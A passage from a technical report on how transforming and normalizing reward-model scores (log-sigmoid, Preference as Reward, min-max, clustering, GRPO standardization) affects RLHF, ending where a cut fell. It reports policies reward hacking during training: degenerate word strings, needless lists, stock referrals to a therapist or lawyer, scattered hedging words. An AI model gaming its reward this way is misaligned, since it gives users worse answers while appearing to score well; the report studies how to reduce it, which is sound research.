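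Pairwise labels don't show whether a response is good in itself, so Wang and colleagues count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$. The Bradley-Terry model supplies that probability, and the transformed reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Centring, or subtracting the reference score, removes the arbitrary per-prompt offset $C(x)$. This offset doesn't affect training on raw scores, but a curve treats high and low scores differently, so without centring the offset would shift each prompt's responses to an arbitrary part of the curve.

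The derivation is only as convincing as its goal, which defines "good" as "better than the reference". Under that definition, a response that is far better than the reference has little more value than one that is clearly better. A developer who wants the best possible response has no reason to accept the definition.

### What squashing does to a gap

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are $\log 99 \approx 4.60$ and $\log 999 \approx 6.91$ points above the reference, a gap of 2.31. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of the better response by $e^{2.31}$, or about 10. After the transformation, the factor is

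$$e^{\log 0.999 - \log 0.99} = \frac{0.999}{0.99} \approx 1.01$$

If the reference is already a decent answer, people would barely notice the difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect it.

The next table shows how much reward a policy gains from a 3-point improvement at different levels. The last column is the plain sigmoid, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which other researchers use.

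| Score relative to the reference | Raw gain | Log-sigmoid gain | Sigmoid gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −6 to −3 | 3 | 2.95 | 0.045 |
| From −3 to 0 | 3 | 2.36 | 0.453 |
| From 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.453 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| From 6 to 9 | 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both flatten out at high scores. When a terrible response improves, the log-sigmoid rises by almost as much as the raw score, while the sigmoid barely changes. The idea that squashing makes training concentrate on the worst responses therefore applies to the log-sigmoid but not to the sigmoid.

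### A comparison at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policy was a small PaLM 2 model, and each reward model had 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". They ran PPO for 20,000 steps with many KL coefficients and compared policies at the same distance from the starting policy.

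The transformed reward gave a higher win rate at every KL level, whether measured by a larger reward model or a PaLM 2 judge. The transformed runs needed a smaller KL coefficient to reach the same divergence, as expected when the reward levels off. Rescaling alone can't explain the higher win rate, because it would only move a policy along the same curve of win rate against KL.

At roughly equal KL, policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Policies trained on raw scores increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists and answered harmlessness prompts with advice to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both patterns were much rarer with the transformed reward.

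Neither part of the transformation improved performance on its own. Centring alone left performance unchanged, which matches the theory, since a per-prompt offset doesn't affect the optimum, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than raw scores.

Some of the advantage would probably appear even if the reward model made no mistakes, because the transformed reward is closer to what the evaluation counts. A win rate gives no extra credit for winning by more, and beyond a certain point neither does the log-sigmoid. For helpfulness, a response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses, which was also the reference level in training, though Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles. The drop in lists and stock advice is better evidence than the win rate that reward hacking decreased.

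The transformation preserves each reward model's ranking, so it can't affect best-of-n with a single reward model, because best-of-n depends only on order. It can affect best-of-n when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses. The log-sigmoid total is higher for the balanced response, by enough to give a probability ratio of about 1.8 at $\beta = 1$.

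### Six versions of one reward model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared a wider range of transformations. The figures here are from their November 2026 revision. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on preferred responses from UltraFeedback, and trained a reward model with about 70% pairwise accuracy. They then ran PPO for one epoch, about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples ten reference responses from the starting policy and averages the sigmoid over them:

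$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

This average is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the starting policy. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with a baseline model's. In the formulas, $\mu$ and $s$ are a running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

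| Version of the scores | Reward used in training | Keeps the full ranking? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | $r$ | Yes | 0.1% |
| Standardized | $(r-\mu)/s$ | Yes, at any one moment | 0.03% |
| Clipped | $r$, limited to between $\mu - s$ and $\mu + s$ | No | 0% |
| Min-max | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | Yes, at any one moment | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, with the 85th percentile as reference | Yes | 47.6% |
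| PAR | Average centred sigmoid | Yes | 70.8% |

The policies with win rates near zero had gotten worse during training. In one example from training on raw scores, the user asks for slides about chip design in aerospace, and the policy replies with a nearly meaningless string of technical and ornamental words.

These results were measured after a full epoch, so they show how well each reward holds up under continued training. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded if they had been stopped earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint, and say its main benefit is a longer period in which training can safely be stopped.

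### Why did min-max work and standardizing fail?

The most informative comparison in the table is between standardizing and min-max scaling. Both subtract one number from the scores and divide by another, so at any given moment they preserve all the relative gaps. Yet standardizing had a win rate of 0.03%, and min-max scaling had one of 67.0%.

Min-max scaling shrinks the scores much more than standardizing does. It divides them by their full range, so they fall between 0 and 1, while standardizing divides them by only one standard deviation. The KL coefficient $\beta$ stays at 0.005, so if the raw scores spanned 20 points, min-max scaling would have the same effect on the optimum as raising $\beta$ twentyfold. The PPO implementation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then normalizes advantages within each batch, so shrinking the rewards makes the KL penalty a larger part of the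 updates rather than simply making the updates smaller.

A developer might therefore have achieved much of the jump from 0.1% to 67.0% by keeping the raw scores and raising $\beta$. The six runs use the same KL coefficient but have different KL divergences, so the table can't separate the effect of squashing from the effect of staying closer to the starting policy. Wang and colleagues' experiment separates these effects better. Fu and colleagues also tested a ceiling on the reward and different KL penalties, and they conclude that a training reward should be bounded and should rise quickly before levelling off.

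Clipping seems to satisfy the first of those conditions, but there are several possible reasons for its failure:

- It creates ties. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie above the upper limit and 16% below the lower one, and the reward no longer separates the responses within either group.
- The limits are the same for every prompt, but the zero level of the scores is not. All the likely responses to a prompt with a high offset may exceed the upper limit, which leaves nothing to learn from except the KL penalty.
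- The limits move. When the policy finds a way to earn higher scores, the running mean follows, and so does the ceiling. A response's reward then depends on when in training the policy wrote it.

Standardizing also makes the critic, the network that predicts rewards for PPO, keep relearning what a given response is worth. Min-max scaling may do the same if new extreme scores keep widening the range.

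The gap between PAR and the log-sigmoid is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The two methods use different reference levels. The log-sigmoid is also at least twice as steep as PAR's sigmoid at and below its reference level, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy less under the log-sigmoid.

### Evidence that the curve itself helps

Fu and colleagues extended three of their most successful runs to a second epoch. PAR's win rate stayed high, while the win rates of min-max and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, declined.

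Passing scores through a curve such as the sigmoid might work better than rescaling them because of how each changes the optimal policy. Take two responses that score 6 and 9 points above the reference. At a KL coefficient of 0.005, the raw scores multiply their probability ratio by $e^{600}$ in favour of the higher-scoring one. Dividing the scores by 20 reduces the factor to $e^{30}$, which is still about ten trillion. Under the sigmoid, the gap is 0.0024 and the factor is only 1.6. No single scaling can remove the incentive to chase extreme scores while leaving a strong incentive to improve ordinary ones.

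In these runs, the extreme scores were also the least reliable. The preference probabilities implied by the reward model tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, but predicted them poorly above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, and the sigmoid flattens steadily beyond that point.

Centring mattered here too. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but the sigmoid of the uncentred score did much worse. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) chooses the level differently. Its reward for image generators has a slope near 1 well below a target score and flattens above it, much like the log-sigmoid. The target comes from the scores of real images that have the desired attribute, and the spread of those scores sets how gradually the curve flattens.

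### The effect depends on the algorithm

In their second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness data, four base models and several training algorithms. Under PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking in three of the four base models, and the win rate then collapsed for two of them. PAR prevented the collapses. Raw scores did not lead to reward hacking in the fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and PAR made little difference to it.

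The results were similar under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also relies on a critic. On raw scores, the win rate against the starting policy fell to 0.40 with Gemma2-2B and to zero with Gemma2-9B. With PAR, Gemma2-2B's win rate stayed near 0.74. Llama-3.1-8B was stable with either reward.

The differences were smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and normalizes rewards within each group. Gemma2-2B was stable with both raw scores and PAR, and Gemma2-9B showed mild reward hacking with both. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.68 with raw scores but fell to 0.52 by the end, while with PAR it ended at about 0.62. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

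This pattern suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from bounding the rewards the critic has to predict, which could otherwise differ greatly in size. Fu and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem that bounds the variance of the discounted sum of rewards by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. But with their discount factor of 0.999, that bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the benefit. Apart from the KL terms, PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, so the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25.

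The Llama result under GRPO is harder to attribute to scale or to a critic, which is some evidence that the relative gaps between scores and the tails of their distribution also matter. PAR reduced reward hacking in that run but didn't prevent it.

### Heavy tails can defeat the KL penalty

Squashing also changes the tails of the scores, and here there is a proof that the difference can be drastic. Let $\bar F(s)$ be the probability that a response from the starting policy scores above $s$. The scores are heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$,

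$$\lim_{s \to \infty} e^{ts}\,\bar F(s) = \infty$$

In other words, extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true value plus error. They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a policy with average reward above $M$ and KL divergence from the starting policy below $\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that each new token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is how RLHF usually works. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such policies can earn arbitrarily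 high average reward while being no better than the starting policy.

The proof uses a policy that behaves normally except on rare occasions. It gives a total probability of $c/s$ to responses that score above some high threshold $s$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. The KL cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\log\frac{c/s}{\bar F(s)}$$

The next table sets $c = 10$ and compares a power-law tail with an exponential one.

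| Threshold $s$ | Share of extreme responses | KL cost if $\bar F(s) = s^{-3}$ | KL cost if $\bar F(s) = e^{-s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As the chosen responses become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra reward shrinks towards zero with the power-law tail but stays close to 10 with the exponential tail.

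Applying a sigmoid to the rewards keeps these responses in the same order but limits how much reward the policy can gain at a small KL divergence. Because the rewards then lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.0003, that is at most about 0.012. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore differ in whether a KL penalty restrains the policy at all.

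The five made-up responses from the start of the report show the same effect on a small scale. Response E scored 40 under the long-tailed model, and the starting policy wrote it once in ten thousand attempts. If the starting policy divides its other attempts equally among A, B, C and D, which score 0, 1, 2 and 3, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes E practically every time. If the scores are first passed through a sigmoid centred on C's score, and $\beta$ is lowered to 0.25 to make up for the sigmoid's maximum slope of one quarter, the optimal policy writes D 61% of the time and E only 0.07%. E still has the highest score, so if it is a case of reward hacking, squashing the scores has made it negligible without changing the ranking.

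### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. A model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible outputs, so their scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, although they may look heavy-tailed over a wide range.

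Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama model. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also didn't find a way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

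Training may produce heavy-tailed rewards that ordinary sampling doesn't reveal. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), heavy tails emerged when a policy learned to exploit a reward model through unusual token sequences. With a KL penalty, the ground-truth reward rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can penalize a policy more heavily for making a rare response much more likely, it generally rose and levelled off. Changing the penalty instead of the scores is therefore another way to deal with heavy tails.

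Light tails don't always prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Yet earlier research found that true quality falls under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the independence assumption fails. For example, if a reward model is accurate about very good and very bad responses but makes large errors on middling ones, the highest scores will mostly belong to middling responses, and squashing the scores won't change which responses score highest.

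Bounding the reward can also cause harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to consider enormous gains or losses.

### When equally good responses get different scores

A sigmoid narrows the gaps between the scores of very good responses, and rounding can remove them. Coarse rewards do have some theoretical support. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) models the developer's choice of reward as a game in which the policy responds to that reward, and finds that the best choice has a hard threshold. Because such a reward creates many ties and can flip when the score changes slightly, the paper replaces it with a sigmoid of adjustable steepness. It proves that, at some steepness, the sigmoid serves the user at least as well as the user's own bounded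 utility would if used as the reward. The proof assumes that the utility is known, so it doesn't address errors in a learned reward model.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, do address such errors. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. Let $u$ be a response's true utility, which comes in whole-number levels, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest score gap that still counts as a tie. They measure two properties:

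$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability is the chance of separating a better response from a worse one, and specificity is the chance of treating equally good responses alike. With $\epsilon = 0$, accuracy as Razin and colleagues define it is a weighted average of the two. But most benchmark pairs have a clear winner, so in practice benchmark accuracy measures only discriminative ability.

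Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, since Farah won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a leading open reward model, scores Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on eight candidate answers is 83.3%, but its specificity is only 25%.

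### Is more reward variance better?

Viswanathan and colleagues offer this in reply to the view that a good reward model should have high reward variance. They argue that variance helps training when it comes from differences between good and bad responses, but that variance among equally good responses gives the policy something irrelevant to optimize.

In their theoretical model, the main source of variance in the scores can change during training. Suppose good responses have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and bad ones between −0.5 and 0.5, so every good response outscores every bad one. If the policy writes good responses half the time, the variance is 0.33, and a quarter of it comes from differences among equally good or equally bad responses. Once the policy writes good responses 99% of the time, the variance is 0.093, and about 89% of it comes from those differences. The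 reward model still ranks good above bad perfectly, but training now mostly rewards whatever quirks raise scores among good responses. Rounding each score to "good" or "bad" would remove that incentive.

This is consistent with the lower bound on training time that Razin and colleagues proved, but it weakens the case for methods that increase variance without regard to where it comes from. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that rounding may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability.

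### Rounding by the reward model's own uncertainty

In practice, nobody knows in advance where to put the thresholds. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the reward model several times while randomly switching off a small share of its units. If the score of a response changes a lot between runs, the model is less certain of it. The method has four steps:

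1. Score each response, then use four dropout runs to estimate the standard deviation of its score.
2. Treat the scores as independent normal variables, and calculate for each pair the probability that the true gap is smaller than a tolerance $\Delta$.
3. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a cut-off $p^*$ for every pair within a cluster.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its cluster: 1 for the lowest, 2 for the next, and so on.

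For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ is 10 and $p^*$ is 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, two responses scored 4 points apart have a 92% chance of a true gap below 10, so they can share a cluster. At 8 points apart, the chance falls to 68%, which is below $p^*$, so they can't.

The last step changes the ranking by creating ties, and it also changes the relative gaps between scores. Clusters with average scores of 0, 1 and 20 would become 1, 2 and 3, which makes the gaps equal.

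Clustering the scores also can't repair a bad ranking. Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart, so they would stay in separate clusters. Farah and Sock are half a point apart and would probably share a cluster, so a correct answer and a wrong one would get the same reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. Clustering raised specificity and lowered discriminative ability for all four. The last column shows how often every correct answer outscored every incorrect one.

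| Reward model | Specificity, raw → clustered | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | All correct answers on top, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The stricter benchmark measure fell sharply in every case because a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as a failure. A developer using that measure to choose between the two versions would always pick the raw scores.

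### Training on rounded scores

To test whether rounding limits the exploitation of irrelevant preferences, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model to favour hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most of its training pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed instructions correctly. In the rest, either 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one had more hedging words. The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reward model's scores.

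On raw scores from the 20% version, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. Its answer to a riddle began as "a Casino possibly a nightclub" and ended up barely coherent, with "possibly" scattered through it. With clustering, hedging increased much less and the policy kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping the extreme scores worked well on the 10% version but very badly on the 20% version, perhaps because it removed more of the signal for correctness than of the signal for hedging.

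They also ran a more realistic test on about 60,000 prompts with the four public reward models, two KL coefficients and three runs per setting. They evaluated each policy on mathematics and instruction following. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as no significant difference. The next table gives the results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scored 47.2%.

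| Reward model | KL coefficient | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
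| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had made the policy much worse than it was at the start. With ArmoRM and GRM at the lower KL coefficient, clustering limited the damage, but the policy still ended below its starting score. With the two Skywork models, training on raw scores did little or no harm, so there was less room for improvement.

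The claim that clustering never made things significantly worse is weaker than it sounds. With Skywork V2 at the higher KL coefficient, the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because the policy in one run answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the actual one. This failure also made the standard deviation very large, which is the only reason the drop doesn't count as significant. Three runs per setting are too few to show how often such failures happen. Raw scores sometimes led to the same failure, so clustering may not have caused it.

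These experiments avoid the main weakness of the PPO comparison. GRPO divides out the overall scale of each group's rewards, so clustering can't have helped by shrinking the scores relative to the KL penalty. The improvements must come from the ties, the evened-out gaps, or both.

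## Does normalizing rewards during training remove the differences?

Normalizing rewards can remove some or all of the differences between two reward models that rank responses alike, depending on the method. GRPO's normalization removes differences in offset and scale on every prompt, but it keeps the relative gaps between scores unless each group has only two responses. It also enlarges tiny gaps, including those that are only noise. Replacing scores with ranks removes every difference but discards any information the gaps carry about quality.

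### One scale for many prompts

The simplest method is to measure the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores on a sample of responses before training. During training, the developer subtracts that fixed mean from every score and divides by that fixed standard deviation. Two reward models that differ only by a constant and an overall factor then give identical rewards, so the same $\beta$ works for both. This method doesn't remove differences in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, in the tails of the score distributions, or in how the scale varies from prompt to prompt.

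With this method, the usually harmless per-prompt offset can affect the policy. Suppose two reward models have the same gaps, with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but the second also has offsets that vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. Its total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$. Dividing by this shrinks its gaps to about a third of the first model's, which affects the best policy in the same way as tripling $\beta$. Measuring the standard deviation within prompts avoids this.

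The algorithm can also normalize rewards with running statistics, which it updates during training. This didn't prevent the collapse in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs.

Another option is to compute the advantages first and then divide the whole batch by a single number. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training agents that answer questions about very large photographs. The method gives some groups of responses extra weight, which dividing each group by its own standard deviation would cancel. A single divisor keeps the ratios between groups and changes only the length of the update.

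A whole-batch scale therefore wouldn't fix the low-variance copy in Razin and colleagues' experiment, because the rescaled prompts would still contribute almost nothing. The shared scale also lets one prompt affect the others. If 47 prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 20, the root mean square is about 3, so the updates from the 47 ordinary prompts are about a third of their usual size.

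### Centring each prompt separately

RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division, remove the offset of each prompt and nothing else. For a group of $K$ responses, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, give the two advantages as

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r$$

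where $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group. The first is always $K/(K-1)$ times the second, so they differ only in the size of the step. Tripling a reward model's scores triples both, and an extreme score produces an extreme advantage.

### What GRPO's division removes

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

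Suppose a second reward model gives the scores $r_i' = a\,r_i + c$, where $a$ is positive and both numbers may differ from prompt to prompt. The group's mean becomes $a\bar r + c$ and its standard deviation becomes $a s$, so

$$A_i' = \frac{a r_i + c - (a \bar r + c)}{a s} = \frac{a(r_i - \bar r)}{a s} = A_i$$

The converse also holds. If two reward models give a group the same advantages, then $r_i' = \bar r' + (s'/s)(r_i - \bar r)$, which has the form $a\,r_i + c$ again. GRPO therefore ignores a difference between two reward models only if it amounts to an offset and a positive scale. The ratio of one gap to another survives, because

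$$\frac{A_i - A_j}{A_k - A_l} = \frac{r_i - r_j}{r_k - r_l}$$

The next table compares three sets of scores that rank A, B and C in the same order.

| Scores for A, B, C | Advantages after centring only | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | −1.3, 0.6, 0.7 | −1.41, 0.65, 0.76 |

GRPO treats the first two reward models the same, although one has gaps 100 times larger. The third still gives B a strong push that the others don't. Some implementations divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing the variance. This changes the first two rows to −1, 0 and 1 but leaves all the ratios the same. The small constant that implementations add to $s$ makes little difference here.

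The squared advantages in a group always add up to $K$, so no single advantage can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$. This limits the effect of a long tail without removing it. In the made-up example from the start of the report, the long tail raised response E's RLOO advantage from 3 to 39 in a group with A, B and C. Under GRPO, it raises that advantage only from 1.52 to 1.73, but it also pushes the advantages of the other three responses closer together. The difference between the advantages of A and C falls from 1.35 to 0.12, so the policy learns almost nothing from the group about which ordinary response is better.

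### With two responses, only the order survives

With $K = 2$, the higher-scoring response has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. So two reward models that rank responses identically, with no ties, produce the same updates, apart from the effect of the small constant. Averaged over many groups, a response's advantage is its chance of beating another response from the current policy minus its chance of losing to one. This difference depends only on the ranking and the policy. Gao and colleagues also observe that standardization in two-sample GRPO keeps only the sign of the gap.

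*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) shows how losing the size of the gap can affect training. Evolution strategies change a model's weights at random and move them in the directions that raise the reward. Cho and Han trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics word problems and question classification. They compared two random directions per step, so the arithmetic is the same as in a group of two.

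With standardized rewards, accuracy collapsed toward zero for every model size and task. Without standardization, accuracy improved in five of the six cases, reaching roughly 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and held steady for the smallest model on mathematics. The proposed explanation is that when rewards barely differ, updates based on raw rewards shrink, while updates based on standardized rewards stay the same size. GRPO estimates its updates differently and usually has larger groups, so these results are evidence about the mechanism but don't predict how GRPO would perform.

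### Near-ties become full-size pushes

The same problem affects larger groups when the responses are about equally good. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is modelled as true quality plus independent noise. If quality varies within a group with variance $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, then

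$$s^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, while the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Noise accounts for 1% of the variance on the first prompt and 80% on the second. With centring alone, the advantages on the second prompt are about a ninth the size of those on the first, so the noise does little harm. GRPO, however, makes the advantages equally large on both prompts.

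Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10,000 prompts from real conversations and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, sampling eight responses per prompt. They compared GRPO with and without the division for three rewards. One was the quality score alone, and the other two multiplied that score by different measures of how much a response differs from the rest of its group. Judge models estimated the win rates, and the last column gives the number of answers with different meanings.

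| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, with → without division | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division from reward normalization improved eight of the nine results. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems where a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, as the paper's explanation predicts for rewards without noise.

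The evidence is limited because each method produced only one trained model, and the uncertainty ranges for the largest Arena-Hard gain overlap slightly. Removing the division also changes the size of the reward signal, and therefore its weight relative to a KL penalty. A third run with one scale for the whole batch would have helped separate that effect from the amplification of noise.

### The KL penalty's weight then varies by prompt

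Where the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as is usual with GRPO, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the policy's scores on prompt $x$. In a large group, the average update follows

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_x}\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \nabla \mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma_x}\Big(\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\sigma_x\, \nabla \mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

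The expression in brackets is the gradient of the ordinary objective with a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma_x$. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.05 stays at 0.05 on a prompt where $\sigma_x$ is 1 but falls to 0.0005 where $\sigma_x$ is 0.01. On the second prompt, a response that leads by 0.01 points has an incentive factor of $e^{0.01/0.0005} = e^{20}$, compared with $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ without the division. The KL penalty is weakest on prompts where the responses' scores vary least, and it weakens during training if the policy's responses become more alike in score.

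Normalization makes the results match for two reward models that differ only in scale. If one model's scores are three times the other's, its $\sigma_x$ is also three times as large, so the ratio of score to effective coefficient is the same for both.

An implementation can instead subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing, as Fu and colleagues did in their PPO runs. The penalty's weight relative to the reward then stays at $\beta$, so tripling the reward model's scores still changes the policy.

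### When the scale carries information

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall size for every prompt whose responses have unequal scores. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction was worth 500 times as much as an improvement in style. If half of a group's responses contain the improvement, GRPO gives them an advantage of 1 whether it is medical or stylistic, so a policy that has to trade one off against the other gets no information about the difference in value.

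In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the news and report probabilities for future events, such as policy decisions. The reward came not from a reward model but from a scoring rule, which compares the reported probabilities with the outcome. They used the Brier score and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under both rules, an honest forecast earns the highest expected reward.

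Standardization breaks that property because the spread of rewards in a group depends on what happened. Let $q(k)$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if $k$ occurs. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, the update aims at the altered probabilities

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. Consider an event with an 80% chance and forecasts that cluster closely around 80%. If the event happens, all the forecasts score well and differ little. If it doesn't, the same forecasts score badly and differ about four times as much. The division therefore gives the likely outcome four times the relative weight it should have, and the target becomes 94% instead of 80%. The calculation gives the same target for both scoring rules. As the forecasts rise,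 the target rises further.

Ye and colleagues did two pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair differed only in the division. The table gives results over all 3,188 test forecasts, with invalid outputs given the worst possible score.

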